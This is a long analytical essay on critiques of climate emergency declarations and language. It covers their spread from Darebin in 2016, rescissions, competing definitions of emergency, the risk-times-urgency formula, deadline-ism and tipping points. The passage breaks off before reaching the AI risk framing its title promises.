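# Critiques of climate emergency rhetoric and their lessons for AI risk framing

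## Climate emergency declarations and where the language came from

A climate emergency declaration is a formal statement by a legislature, council or other institution that climate change is an emergency. It usually brings no new legal powers. Darebin, a council in the northern suburbs of Melbourne, passed the first one in December 2016, and more than 2,300 jurisdictions, most of them local councils, have since followed. McHugh, Lemos and Morrison (2021) report in *Risk? Crisis? Emergency?* that Oxford Dictionaries chose "climate emergency" as its Word of the Year for 2019, after its use rose more than a hundredfold in twelve months. Some of the most persistent critics of emergency language are scholars who accept the science and want faster action. They worry that it makes people give up, narrows policy, exhausts campaigners or gives governments an excuse to bypass democratic procedure.

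### From Darebin to the national votes

*Climate Code Red*, a 2008 book by the Australian campaigners David Spratt and Philip Sutton, made the case for treating climate change as an emergency before governments began declaring one. In May 2016 activists launched a petition on Climate Emergency Declaration, a campaign website that now also counts declarations. In it they asked every Australian parliament and council to declare an emergency, cut emissions to zero, start drawing carbon dioxide out of the air and press other governments to do the same. They cited wartime economies as proof that nations can restructure quickly, and they rejected the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C as unsafe.

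The campaign first won in Darebin. Local groups had petitioned the council for years and run their own candidates, and before the 2016 council election a majority of candidates signed a pledge to act on the emergency. On 5 December, at their first meeting, the new councillors voted unanimously to recognise "a state of climate emergency that requires urgent action by all levels of government". Darebin Council's *Resource for Effective Local Government Climate Emergency Response* (2019) explains that campaigners started with councils because there are so many that they could always find a few willing to go early, and because councils copy one another. Darebin then lobbied its neighbours. In May 2017 the association of local governments in the state of Victoria passed a Darebin motion with the support of 77 per cent of voting municipalities, according to Climate Emergency Declaration.

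Only a small number of councils had taken up the idea before late 2018. In October of that year, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Stacey (2022), in *The Public Law Paradoxes of Climate Emergency Declarations*, credits the report with helping to propel the activism that followed. The IPCC described catastrophic impacts beyond 1.5°C and projected that the world could stay within the limit if it cut emissions to 45 per cent below 2010 levels by 2030 and to net zero by 2050. Campaigners soon shortened this to a deadline of "12 years".

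Two protest movements spread the message beyond readers of IPCC reports. Greta Thunberg, a Swedish teenager, began a school strike outside her country's parliament in August 2018, and by the following spring students were striking around the world. Extinction Rebellion, a British group launched in October 2018, demanded that the government "tell the truth" by declaring an emergency, and in April 2019 its supporters blocked roads and bridges in central London. According to a Newswise press release about a scholarly review of emergency language, the school strikes influenced local authorities' decisions to declare emergencies.

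National declarations came in quick succession in 2019. Scotland's first minister declared a climate emergency at a party conference on 28 April, and the Welsh government followed a day later. On 1 May the House of Commons approved a motion from the opposition Labour Party. Ireland's parliament declared an emergency in the second week of May, and Canada's House of Commons did so on 17 June. France's parliament voted in June and again in September, and the European Parliament made its declaration in November. Which country was first depends on what counts as a national declaration. The Scottish declaration was a speech, the Commons motion did not bind the government, and one of the campaign's histories lists Ireland as first.

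### How many, and how many have withdrawn

According to Climate Emergency Declaration's latest total, 2,366 jurisdictions in 40 countries have declared a climate emergency. These jurisdictions are home to more than a billion people and include 18 national governments. More than half are in Canada (635), the United Kingdom (over 600) and Australia (over 100). Darebin Council's *Climate emergency declaration and plan* gives a higher figure, "more than 2500", but does not list the jurisdictions.

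The site's stated rule is to count only binding motions, but a 2025 post there by Climate Emergency Declaration describes the declarations as typically non-binding resolutions that commit a council to writing an action plan. The total is therefore better read as a count of formal votes than as a count of governments that took on a legal duty.

The number of climate emergency declarations has nearly stopped growing. Campaigners had counted 1,488 by May 2020 and 2,248 by July 2022, but only about 120 more in the four years since. The pandemic explains part of the slowdown, according to a 2022 analysis on Climate Emergency Declaration. Another cause is that few English councils in the middle tier of local government were left to recruit, since 265 of the 333 had already declared by April 2020. The compilers rely largely on English-language news, the analysis adds, so they have probably missed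 declarations in countries such as Italy and Germany.

Some councils have rescinded their declarations. Port Macquarie-Hastings in New South Wales withdrew its declaration in February 2022, less than a year after passing it. Mornington Peninsula in Victoria declared unanimously in 2019 and rescinded by six votes to five in April 2025. Three months later, Durham became the first British council to rescind, after the right-wing party Reform UK took control. De Quay and Sethi (2026), of the London School of Economics, found that three of the ten English councils Reform UK won in 2025 had rescinded declarations within a year. Newcastle-under-Lyme revoked its 2019 declaration in July 2026 as part of a plan it says will save £6.2 million (Lepone, 2026, *Council calls off climate emergency declaration*). Coffs Harbour in New South Wales rescinded its declaration that September (Mahony, 2026, *Coffs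 Harbour council rescinds climate emergency declaration*).

These are a handful of cases against more than two thousand, and local climate policy more broadly has moved in both directions. *Research reveals gaps in council climate action* (Lepone, 2026) reports that 20 British councils have dropped their net zero targets since 2025, while 28 have strengthened theirs.

### Using the word, passing a declaration, invoking powers

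Newspapers changed their language too. In May 2019 the Guardian revised its style guide to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change", and "global heating" to "global warming". TheWrap's *Guardian Issues New Style Guide* reported that it would also replace "climate sceptic" with "climate science denier". The paper discouraged "climate change" but did not ban it, according to eceee's *No more climate change*. The Guardian's editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, said the phrase sounded "rather passive and gentle" when scientists were describing a catastrophe.

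A change of this kind binds only the paper's own journalists. A council that passes a declaration goes further by putting its members on record and typically instructing its staff to produce an action plan within three to six months. Neither step lets anyone suspend a law, which requires a government to invoke emergency powers under a statute or constitution. Indira Gandhi did this in India between 1975 and 1977, when she ruled by decree and suspended many civil rights. Scholars use the term "state of exception" for a period when a government sets aside ordinary law or procedure to meet a threat.

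Stacey, a legal scholar who examined declarations from Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, places them between conventional states of emergency and mere rhetoric. The executive orders a conventional state of emergency under existing emergency law, whereas legislatures and councils issue most climate emergency declarations. These declarations do not authorise evacuations or the seizure of property. Stacey still does not dismiss them, because some came with new legislation and all of them acknowledge a responsibility to act.

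McHugh and colleagues use the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing, which is selecting some aspects of an issue and making them stand out to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its moral weight or its remedy. A crisis is a development that members of a community widely see as an urgent threat to its core values and structures. By this definition, whether the collapse of a coral reef is a crisis depends on how people interpret it. "Emergency" is narrower and implies danger, immediacy and some element of surprise, as with a heart attack or an earthquake. Campaigners tend to use the two words interchangeably. An emergency frame presents a problem as a grave threat that calls for immediate and exceptional action. The older frame of "climate risk" placed the harm in the future, as something to calculate and manage.

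Darebin's guide also separates the emergency *situation*, meaning dangerous changes to the climate, from the emergency *response*, meaning mobilization at a scale and speed that would restore a safe climate. This distinction helps clarify most of the disputes over the language. Many of the critics accept that the changes are dangerous but reject the emergency response.

### The case for the language

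Advocates give three main reasons, and they stand or fall on different evidence.

One argument for emergency language is that it is accurate. The ecologist William Ripple and colleagues wrote in 2020 that scientists have a moral obligation to warn humanity of catastrophic threats and to "tell it like it is". Viner likewise said the Guardian wanted to be scientifically precise. If climate change is an emergency, calling it one is honest even if the word persuades nobody. Experiments on persuasion therefore cannot refute this argument, though they may give a speaker reasons to choose a different true description.

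Advocates also predict that the word will break complacency. Spratt's 2019 guide for councils describes an "emergency mode" in which a government stops treating the problem as business as usual, takes the worst case seriously and works towards one clear purpose. Darebin's guide adds that people who do not feel that they are in an emergency will find strong measures hard to justify. In a single personal account in The Conversation, an ecologist credited the change of language, rather than years of reading and producing climate research, with finally changing the writer's behaviour. Stacey also cites the geographer Ben Anderson, who points out that people declare emergencies when they think action can still make a difference, which suggests that the word conveys hope as well as alarm.

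The remaining reason is accountability, since a government that declares an emergency gives its citizens a standard to hold it to. When Mornington Peninsula's councillors debated withdrawal, Michael Stephens argued that the emergency plan had been more than a symbol because it made the council answerable for its climate projects. Darebin's guide applies the standard to other councils, and criticises some groups for talking of an emergency while setting targets for 2050.

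Nobody agreed in advance on a standard for the declarations. Quartz observed in 2022 that they share no definition of a climate emergency. When councillors ask whether a 2050 target is good enough, Climate Emergency Declaration tells them that each council must decide for itself. So a council that declares an emergency and aims for 2050 has broken no promise, regardless of what Darebin thinks of that target. Citizens can hold the council to the plan it wrote, but the word "emergency" adds little to that plan.

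### The objections

The critics do not all make the same complaint, and some of their complaints pull against each other. The main ones are these:

- Climate change will last for generations, while an emergency in the ordinary sense is sudden and soon over.
- Emergency talk leans on deadlines, and what Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues call "deadline-ism" implies that action after a fixed date is too late.
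- Frightening messages may produce fatalism, the belief that nothing people do can change the outcome.
- People may have only so much worry or attention to spend, and may stop responding to an alarm that never ends.
- Constant urgency wears out the activists who live with it.
- A single urgent goal pushes aside others, such as reducing poverty, and rewards quick fixes and symbolic gestures.
- The language can help governments justify a state of exception, which is why an Indian scientist quoted by Scrutton (2019), in *Can declaring a climate emergency have unintended consequences?*, objects to the term.
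- The Second World War, which many advocates take as their model, may be a poor guide to rebuilding an energy system in peacetime.

### Two attempts to organize the debate

James Patterson of Utrecht University and five colleagues reviewed the social science in *The political effects of emergency frames in sustainability* (2021). They treat the effects as variable, and Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies* summarizes how the same frame can have opposite effects. An emergency frame may focus public attention, or it may split attention between several crises and leave people too frightened or guilty to act. It may give new groups a platform, but it may also give opponents one if it deepens polarization. Politicians may decide faster but lose the time they need for "puzzling", the slow search for a politically feasible solution. The pressure of an emergency can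 also make people want to return to normal when the problem requires a lasting change in what normal is.

Patterson and colleagues expect the emergency frame to be much less risky in a robust democracy than in a polarized one, and they worry most about authoritarian settings. They advise seeking enough friction to hold political attention without overwhelming citizens and officials, and treating the frame as "just one tool in the kit".

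McHugh and colleagues put the variation somewhere else, in the interests and perceptions of the politicians who have to respond. They describe four pathways.

| How political actors see it | What they do about blame | What policy tends to follow |
|---|---|---|
| The emergency is an opportunity | Focus blame and attack the status quo | "Treatment" policy, aimed at causes |
| The emergency is a threat to their preferences | Diffuse blame and defend the status quo | "Placebo" policy, which relieves pressure |
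| There is no emergency yet, but there is a risk | Limit blame, which leaves room for cross-party agreement | Measures against future harm |
| There is no emergency | Assign no blame | No change |

McHugh and colleagues' example of treatment policy is the Green New Deal, a proposal from American Democrats to decarbonize the economy and pursue social justice together. Placebo policy lets a government appear to act without addressing the causes. They point to Australia as an example, where governments responded to mass coral bleaching with reef restoration and adaptation but made little effort to cut emissions. On this account, louder alarm does not reliably produce better policy, because it raises the pressure on everyone, and politicians who feel threatened by that pressure have more reason to adopt placebo policies.

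McHugh and colleagues did not test their typology. They built it from influential works they selected, and they did not estimate how often each pathway occurs. The later withdrawals offer a rough check on it. Port Macquarie-Hastings fits the third pathway well, because its councillors deleted the word "emergency" from their climate policy and kept the rest. Durham is harder to place. Its new majority scrapped the climate emergency and immediately declared a "social care emergency", so its members evidently did not object to emergency declarations as such.

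## Can a problem that lasts decades be an emergency?

The simplest objection to the phrase "climate emergency" concerns the meaning of a word. A house catches fire without warning, firefighters put it out within hours, and the emergency is over. Climate change has been building since the nineteenth century and will outlast everyone now alive. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. An emergency begins suddenly.
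2. An emergency is short and comes to an end.
3. Climate change did not begin suddenly, is not short and has no end in sight.
4. Therefore climate change is not an emergency.

Climate change's slow onset and long duration rule it out as an emergency only if every emergency must be sudden and short. If most emergencies are sudden and short but don't have to be, climate change could be an unusual one.

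### Must an emergency be sudden and short?

Dictionary definitions support the first premise. Maloy, in *Beyond Crisis and Emergency*, consulted half a dozen English dictionaries published since the 1960s and drew from them a two-part definition of an emergency as a sudden, unexpected situation that requires a prompt response. The sociologist Craig Calhoun (2010), in *The Idea of Emergency*, finds a similar picture in news coverage of wars and disasters, but he warns that it describes how people imagine emergencies better than the events themselves. The Ethiopian famine of 1984–85 shocked the world, but it came at the end of a drought cycle that went back to the 1960s, under a government that had been squeezing the countryside for years. Calhoun writes that emergencies usually have early warnings and feel most sudden to people who first hear of them on the evening news.

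The second premise also has counterexamples. Calhoun notes that people still called the situation of displaced Palestinians an "emergency" after more than sixty years. The legal philosopher François Tanguay-Renaud (2013), in *Basic Challenges for Governance in Emergencies*, lists Egypt, Syria, Israel, Brunei and Swaziland among the states that claimed for decades that emergencies justified harsh powers. Someone who holds that emergencies are short could answer that these governments were abusing the word.

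Word counts give that answer some support. In *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action*, the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein (2015) searched Google's database of printed English and found that writers use "permanent crisis" and "chronic crisis" more than "permanent emergency" and "chronic emergency", even after allowing for how common each noun is. So "long emergency" does sound odd in ordinary English. But odd usage is weak evidence that a long emergency is impossible, and dictionary definitions include typical features as well as required ones.

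The definition in Tanguay-Renaud's *Making Sense of 'Public' Emergencies* (2009) leaves out both conditions. It describes an emergency as a situation, "often unforeseen", that carries a risk of significant harm and a need to act urgently to avert or reduce it. The word "often" allows for emergencies that people see coming. A hurricane is still an emergency for the people in its path even if forecasters warned them days ahead.

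Some part of an emergency does have to be short, though. In *What do we mean when we say climate change is urgent?*, Wilson and Orlove (2019) borrow Ben Anderson's idea of an "interval", the time between the start of something new and the point at which the outcome is settled. Action can make a difference only during that interval, and a long problem can contain a short one. If only the interval has to be short, the second premise needs rewriting, and the third no longer settles the question.

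### Maloy's alternative: a political epic

Maloy's case is subtler than the four-step argument. Maloy grants that climate change is an emergency in scale, and in the loose modern sense in which "crisis" and "emergency" are interchangeable. The objection concerns the older, narrower meanings of the two words. In the narrow sense, an emergency is a danger near its beginning, which calls for reacting and limiting the damage. A crisis is a danger near its end, at a turning point after which things settle for better or worse, and it calls for steering through that turning point. The Covid-19 pandemic had both phases. Governments first restricted gatherings to buy time, which was emergency management, and then used the time to develop treatments and new working arrangements.

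Maloy argues that climate change is neither an emergency nor a crisis. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that most of the effect of today's emissions will arrive after a couple of decades and continue for generations. Nobody can "stop the bleeding" by acting quickly, because damage will go on for at least another generation whatever anyone does. It isn't a crisis either, because nobody can tell where the turning point lies. Maloy doesn't think tipping points, thresholds beyond which a system reorganizes, make it one. Their effects could take anything from a decade to thousands of years, while people act together over months, years or at most generations.

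Maloy proposes calling climate change a political epic instead. An epic is a gradual collective effort against a problem with obscure origins, and its outcomes bring no climax. Maloy's model is the Cold War, which lasted nearly half a century, included emergencies and crises such as Suez and Cuba, and ended in a way hardly anyone foresaw. An epic rewards endurance, which Maloy illustrates with Jane Pittman, the heroine of Ernest Gaines's novel, who lives through slavery, two world wars and the civil rights protests.

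The epic captures the length of the problem well, but the obscure origins fit less well. Scientists identified the cause long ago, so Maloy has to locate the obscurity in the past, when people emitted greenhouse gases without knowing what they were doing. The argument against "emergency" also has a gap. By Maloy's own account, the remedy for an emergency is to limit damage, and cutting emissions does that, even though some further harm is now unavoidable. Firefighters who cannot save one house still protect the next. The objection is still right that the benefit comes decades later, so nobody sees the damage slow at the time. That delay is a serious political difficulty, but it does not determine how soon a government has to begin.

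### An emergency as a ratio

Seven climate scientists have offered a definition that makes the timing of action central and ignores how the problem began. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, define an emergency E as risk R multiplied by urgency U:

E = R × U = p × D × τ / T

The terms are:

- p is the probability that the bad outcome happens.
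- D is the damage if it does. Multiplying p by D gives risk in the insurer's sense, an expected loss.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) is the reaction time, meaning how long the response takes from the alert onwards.
- T is the intervention time, meaning how long people have left in which they can still avoid the outcome.

By this definition, a situation is an emergency if risk and urgency are both high. If the time needed to respond (τ) is longer than the time available (T), Lenton and colleagues write, "we have lost control".

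Suppose a town lies below an ageing dam. In ten years silt will have raised the water to a dangerous level, and the dam will then have a one in ten chance of collapsing and doing £500 million of damage. Strengthening it takes two years. The risk is 0.1 × £500 million, or £50 million. The urgency is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2, so E is £10 million. If the town waits six years, the urgency rises to 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, and E to £25 million. After eight years the urgency is 1 and E is £50 million. After nine years the urgency is 2, E is £100 million, and the builders can no longer finish in time. The probability and the damage have not changed, so the tenfold rise in E comes entirely from the delay.

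E also keeps rising after the repair has become impossible, so a high score doesn't show whether the repair is worth starting. In the ninth year the town needs an evacuation plan, which takes only weeks and so has a low ratio of time needed to time left. The formula therefore gives an answer only for a specified outcome and response. Multiplying risk by urgency also conflicts with the rule that both must be high. A £5 billion risk that takes one year to fix, with a century in which to do it, scores £50 million. The dam gets the same score at the last moment when it can still be repaired, but nobody would call the £5 billion risk an emergency. PIK, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, quotes the co-author Hans Joachim Schellnhuber as saying that the formula helps in "fathoming how far we have gone down the road to disaster". It is better suited to that than to choosing what to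 do next.

For climate change, Lenton and colleagues put the reaction time, the time needed to reach net zero emissions, at 30 years at best. The ratio of reaction time to T is then 0.5 if the world has 60 years left to prevent tipping, and 3 if it has ten. Lenton and colleagues argue that T "could already have shrunk towards zero", but they infer this from changes in ice sheets, forests and ocean currents rather than calculating it.

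If they are right, people may already have lost control of whether tipping happens. It would be odd to call that an emergency, because in an emergency there is still something to save. Rubenstein likewise distinguishes an emergency from a catastrophe, in which the bad outcome has already occurred. Lenton and colleagues say that the speed of the damage may still be partly under control. They estimate that the world may already be committed to about ten metres of sea-level rise, which could take 10,000 years at 1.5°C of warming but less than 1,000 years above 2°C. This is a good reason to cut emissions fast, but the outcome to prevent is then rapid damage rather than tipping, and they give neither τ nor T for rapid damage.

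### An asteroid, a poison and a famine

Simpler cases show where each definition goes wrong. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 50 years, and engineers need 45 years to build and fly the mission that deflects it. Someone who reserves "emergency" for sudden, short events couldn't call this one until the impact was near, when it would be too late to stop. Under the ratio definition, the asteroid is an emergency on the day astronomers find it.

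| Years after discovery | Work left ÷ time left, if work starts at once | Work left ÷ time left, if work starts in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 ÷ 50 = 0.90 | 45 ÷ 50 = 0.90 |
| 5 | 40 ÷ 45 = 0.89 | 45 ÷ 45 = 1.00 |
| 10 | 35 ÷ 40 = 0.88 | 45 ÷ 40 = 1.13 |
| 40 | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.50 | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.50 |
| 45 | 0 ÷ 5 = 0 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2.00 |

If the engineers start promptly, the urgency falls even as the asteroid gets closer, but if they start late, it rises despite their work. In both columns, the first five years determine the outcome, and that is when the public would be least likely to feel alarmed.

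Wilson and Orlove help explain the mismatch. They treat urgency as mainly an internal state, a felt pressure to act, whereas "crisis" and "emergency" describe how people perceive the world outside them. In their sense, urgency need not involve a threat, since an opportunity can also be urgent. Lenton and colleagues use the same word for a ratio. A 45-year engineering schedule can have a high ratio without making anyone feel pressure to act, and one reason to call it an emergency is to create that feeling.

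A slow poison shows even more clearly that the deadline for acting can come long before the harm. Suppose the poison kills after ten years, but the antidote works only within an hour of exposure and takes half an hour to fetch. The ratio of time needed to time available is 0.5, and people would call an ambulance even though death is a decade away. If the hour passes without treatment, the emergency is over because the antidote can no longer help, although the patient is still going to die.

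Tanguay-Renaud gives a real example of the same kind. Early settlers in Canada had to store food in summer to survive the winter, so they needed to act immediately even though the harm was months away. Yet they did this every year, and it would be strange to say that they lived through an emergency each summer. The stakes were life and death and the ratio in Lenton and colleagues' formula was high, but the work was routine. The formula doesn't account for whether a situation is out of the ordinary, and the critics are right to defend that part of the everyday meaning of "emergency".

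A chronic famine is a hard case for both sides. If an emergency must be short, a famine that lasts long enough stops being one, which is a cruel result. The formula does not apply neatly either, because the bad outcome has already begun. It works better for one hungry person at a time. If someone will die in a week and food takes three days to arrive, the ratio is 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43, and the calculation starts again for the next person. Aid agencies use a cruder test. According to LSE's Emergency Governance Initiative, the World Health Organization's usual threshold for an emergency is one death a day for every 10,000 people. In a region of one million, that means 100 deaths a day, regardless of how the crisis began.

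Any threshold leaves some people below it. A region of the same size that loses 90 people a day for ten years never qualifies, but it loses more than four times as many as a region that loses 200 a day for one year. Rubenstein thinks emergency politics is biased in this way. She suggests studying emergency *claims*, which particular people make to particular audiences, who then accept, ignore or reject them. To succeed, such a claim usually has to compare the present with a better past, which people whose lives have always been bad cannot do. She calls the claims "Janus-faced" because they serve both the weak and the strong, and she finds that they often reinforce existing hierarchies.

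Climate change fits this scheme only partly. It has a clear historical benchmark, the climate before industrialization, which supports calling it an emergency, but each year of warming makes abnormal conditions more familiar. Her approach also helps explain what happened in Durham, where councillors scrapped one emergency and declared another at the same time. They disagreed about which claim deserved a public response, and a definition of "emergency" would not have settled that.

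### Acting now and acting exceptionally

The asteroid and poison examples show that a distant harm can require action today. To that extent the four-step argument fails, and climate change may be an emergency even though it will last for centuries. But under the previous section's definition, an emergency requires action that is *exceptional* as well as immediate, and the two examples do not show that the action must be exceptional.

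In the poison case, the task takes less than an hour. The driver can run red lights because the ordinary rules will apply again that evening. The asteroid mission takes 45 years and would need money from about eleven successive parliaments, engineers who are not yet born, and many chances to correct mistakes. A government that bypassed its legislature might start a few months sooner, but it would then have to keep bypassing it for decades or ask the members it had shut out to fund the rest of the mission.

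The second part of Anderson's account of emergency, as Wilson and Orlove present it, explains the difference. Besides an interval in which action still counts, an emergency brings a sense that only the present exists, so any pause seems a dangerous delay and democratic habits seem an obstacle. A programme to replace an energy system has such an interval, but it cannot be run for thirty years as if only the present existed, and most of its decisions are not due yet. Maloy makes a related point about the classic liberal defence of suspending democratic procedure, which holds that a suspension can protect democracy if it is limited in time and scope. A suspension that lasts decades fails the main condition of that defence.

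Advocates can reply that by "exceptional" they mean the scale of the effort and that they don't want to suspend anything. The reply is fair, since most climate declarations bring no new powers. The law also treats emergencies as a matter of degree. According to Tanguay-Renaud, Canada's Emergencies Act gives the government wide discretion in a war but only a limited list of closely tailored measures in a natural disaster or a pandemic. If "emergency" implies only a large effort, the word is safer but less distinctive, because governments build railways and power grids over decades without declaring an emergency. In *The Politics of Emergency Claim-Making*, a description of her book project, Rubenstein calls emergency claims "a poisoned chalice" and one response to urgency among others.

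### Ending an emergency

In *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous*, the geographer Mike Hulme (2019) complains broadly that emergencies narrow policy, but he also finds it hard to see how a government could undeclare a climate emergency. Only meeting the carbon targets would justify doing so, and those lie decades ahead, so the emergency becomes "quasi-permanent". This matters because law normally relies on time to keep emergency power in check. Stacey includes how time does this among the legal puzzles that the climate declarations expose.

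Hulme's point has not held up as a prediction, because a council can end its declaration with a vote, and several have. Others have kept theirs. *Bid to review Kāpiti Coast climate emergency declaration fails* (Wong, 2026) reports that councillors in the New Zealand district rejected a motion to review their declaration in June 2026. But the withdrawals support Hulme's underlying complaint. Durham withdrew its declaration after a change of majority, and Newcastle-under-Lyme did so as part of a savings plan. Neither council had a test for deciding that the danger had passed, so both decided on other grounds.

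The ratio could in principle supply the missing test. In the asteroid case, a government might declare an emergency at 0.9 and end it at 0.5, with the mission on schedule and five years to spare. For climate change, the test fails if T, the time left to prevent tipping, is close to zero, as Lenton and colleagues suspect. The ratio then stays above one until almost no work remains and the world has nearly reached net zero, so their formula gives the same end date that Hulme objects to.

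A council could avoid the problem by using the word "emergency" for a smaller task. Most declarations already require staff to write an action plan. If the emergency covered only writing, funding and adopting that plan, anyone could check when it started and finished, and the decades of work afterwards could go through ordinary budgets and elections.

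## Deadlines, tipping points and the claim that every increment matters

Lenton and colleagues could only infer how much time is left to prevent tipping, but from late 2018 campaigners had a definite figure of 12 years. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces that figure through several conversions, from one word in a treaty to a countdown clock, and calls the result "deadline-ism".

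### From "dangerous" to 2030

Governments set out in the 1992 United Nations climate convention to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without saying how much warming would be dangerous. Researchers considered measuring danger by greenhouse gas concentrations, ocean heat or sea level before global temperature became the preferred measure. A limit of 2°C above the pre-industrial level gained support from the mid-1990s. Governments added 1.5°C in the 2015 Paris Agreement, although Asayama and colleagues think it looked more like an aspiration at the time. After the IPCC's 2018 report, campaigners treated 1.5°C as the limit of safe warming.

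A temperature limit can be converted into a deadline because peak warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. Each limit therefore corresponds to an amount that they can still emit, known as a carbon budget. Dividing the budget by yearly emissions gives the number of years it will last at that rate. Suppose the remaining budget is 420 billion tonnes and the world emits 42 billion tonnes a year, which is close to the IPCC's 2018 figures for a two-in-three chance of staying within 1.5°C. The budget then lasts 10 years.

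A carbon budget of 420 billion tonnes of CO2 lasts ten years if emissions stay at 42 billion tonnes a year. If emissions start falling at once in a straight line, the same budget covers a 20-year decline to zero, because ½ × 42 × 20 = 420. If the world waits five years before starting, it uses up 210 billion tonnes, and the remaining 210 billion cover a decline of only ten years. Each year of delay therefore shortens the time available for the decline by two years. This is a strong argument for starting soon, but it doesn't imply that anything special happens in year ten, because the first tonne over the budget warms the planet about as much as the last tonne within it.

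The IPCC based its own range largely on a different calculation, which extended the observed rate of warming into the future. Warming had reached about 1°C and was rising by about 0.2°C per decade, so the remaining half a degree would take roughly 25 years. Allowing for uncertainty, the IPCC concluded that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. That is 12 to 34 years from 2018, and the slogan "12 years left" gave only the early end of the range.

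The year 2030 is also when emissions would have to be down 45 per cent on the IPCC's path to staying within 1.5°C. Saying in 2018 that the world had 12 years to cut emissions by nearly half was a fair summary of that path, but saying that it had 12 years to prevent a catastrophe was not.

### The case against deadlines

Asayama and colleagues expect politicians who face a tight deadline to look for an extension. One way is to change the date at which the carbon budget is assessed. A budget for 1.5°C can be assessed when the temperature first passes 1.5°C, or decades later, when the temperature has come back down. Allowing for overshoot, which means temporarily exceeding a temperature limit, therefore extends the deadline by years without any immediate cut in emissions.

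Politicians can also respond to a deadline by leaving part of the problem for later. Psychologists who study scarcity find that people who are short of something concentrate on the pressing need, neglect other matters and borrow without properly weighing the consequences. In climate policy, the equivalent of borrowing might be solar geoengineering, which could hold temperatures down while emissions continue and leave later generations to remove the carbon.

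Asayama and colleagues worry most about credibility. A countdown clock suggests sudden catastrophe at the deadline, but they expect the damage to be mostly intermittent, slow and gradual. If the date passes and civilization is still there, people may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm. According to Asayama and colleagues, most scientists regarded the 12-year claim as misleading, but the IPCC and most researchers kept quiet about it. The group wanted the IPCC to challenge the claim openly.

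These were predictions, and the commentary contains no data on how the public or politicians respond to a missed deadline. Several dates and limits have passed since, so some of the predictions can now be checked.

### What happened when the dates passed

In 2017 *Nature* published "Three years to safeguard our climate", an essay by Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN climate secretariat during the Paris talks, and several prominent colleagues. They wrote that emissions had to begin falling by 2020 and listed targets for that year. *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (Legal Planet, 2020), by the legal scholar Jesse Reynolds, compared those targets with the latest figures.

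| Target for 2020 | Latest figure in mid-2020 |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% (2019) |
| Electric vehicles make up at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% (2019) |
| Cities upgrade at least 3% of buildings a year to near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% for renovations of any kind (2019) |
| Climate finance reaches $1 trillion a year | $546 billion (2018) |
| Green bonds exceed ten times the 2016 total of $81 billion | About $255 billion (2019) |

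Emissions fell in 2020, but only because the pandemic slowed the world economy, and they were already rebounding by June. Reynolds argued that missed deadlines leave supporters despondent and give opponents grounds for attack, especially if the people who set the deadline then extend it. He cited Al Gore's 2006 warning that the world had ten years to act before a point of no return. Reynolds's argument was an opinion, and he did not measure whether supporters became despondent.

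The 2017 warning has held up fairly well. Figueres and colleagues said that unless emissions were falling by 2020, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable", because every year of level emissions makes the necessary decline steeper. They did not predict disaster in 2020 itself. In 2024 the world had its first calendar year more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, and the Global Tipping Points Conference's *Decisive Action Needed* (2025) projected that warming would exceed 1.5°C within a few years. The consequence of missing the 2020 date is therefore arriving roughly as forecast, but it is a change in a long-term average that nobody could have observed on the day the deadline passed.

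The year 2024 did not breach the Paris limit, which refers to the average over decades because natural swings push single years up and down. But the public may not make that distinction. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) expect a loss of credibility if people believe that 1.5°C is a physical threshold and see no obvious change when the world crosses it. They present this as a hypothesis to test, based on studies of false alarms in weather forecasting. It is plausible, although people learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, while many of the consequences of passing 1.5°C will take decades to appear.

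By 2026 researchers were debating what should happen after warming passes the limit. PIK's *Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks* (2026) summarizes a review of the risks of overshoot. According to The Ecologist's *Climate nears tipping points*, the reviewers conclude that temperatures must eventually return to around 1°C and warn that the world could reach up to eight tipping points. The benchmark has therefore moved, much as Asayama and colleagues predicted, but a return to around 1°C is a stricter long-term goal than the one governments set in Paris.

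Whether overshoot is an honest plan or a way to hide failure depends on whether the temperature can come back down. Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, ran a simple climate model 2,237 times on an emissions path that reaches net zero around mid-century, with a median peak close to 1.5°C. They calculated how much more carbon dioxide people would have to remove than they emit to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. Many runs required none, but a quarter of all runs required more than 400 billion tonnes.

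Methods other than planting trees currently remove about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At that rate, removing 400 billion tonnes would take 200,000 years. Even if the rate grew a thousandfold, it would take 200 years, and forests could do only part of the rest. This is good evidence for the worry about borrowed time, because a government that counts on overshoot is relying on carbon removal at a scale nobody yet knows how to achieve.

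### Are tipping points cliffs?

Critics who say there is no cliff have to address tipping points. If an ice sheet or an ocean current has a threshold, then action after crossing it would in some sense be too late. Kopp and colleagues object to putting so many different changes under one label and to using that label to create urgency, but they don't deny that the climate can change abruptly or irreversibly.

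Their first complaint is that the examples have too little in common. The loss of an ice sheet is self-amplifying and irreversible, but it isn't abrupt on a human timescale. Arctic summer sea ice was the first tipping point that researchers proposed, but its decline now appears to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying. A review put the threshold for the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the current system that carries heat northwards, between 1.4°C and 8.0°C of warming. There may not even be a single threshold temperature, because in at least some climate models the circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions.

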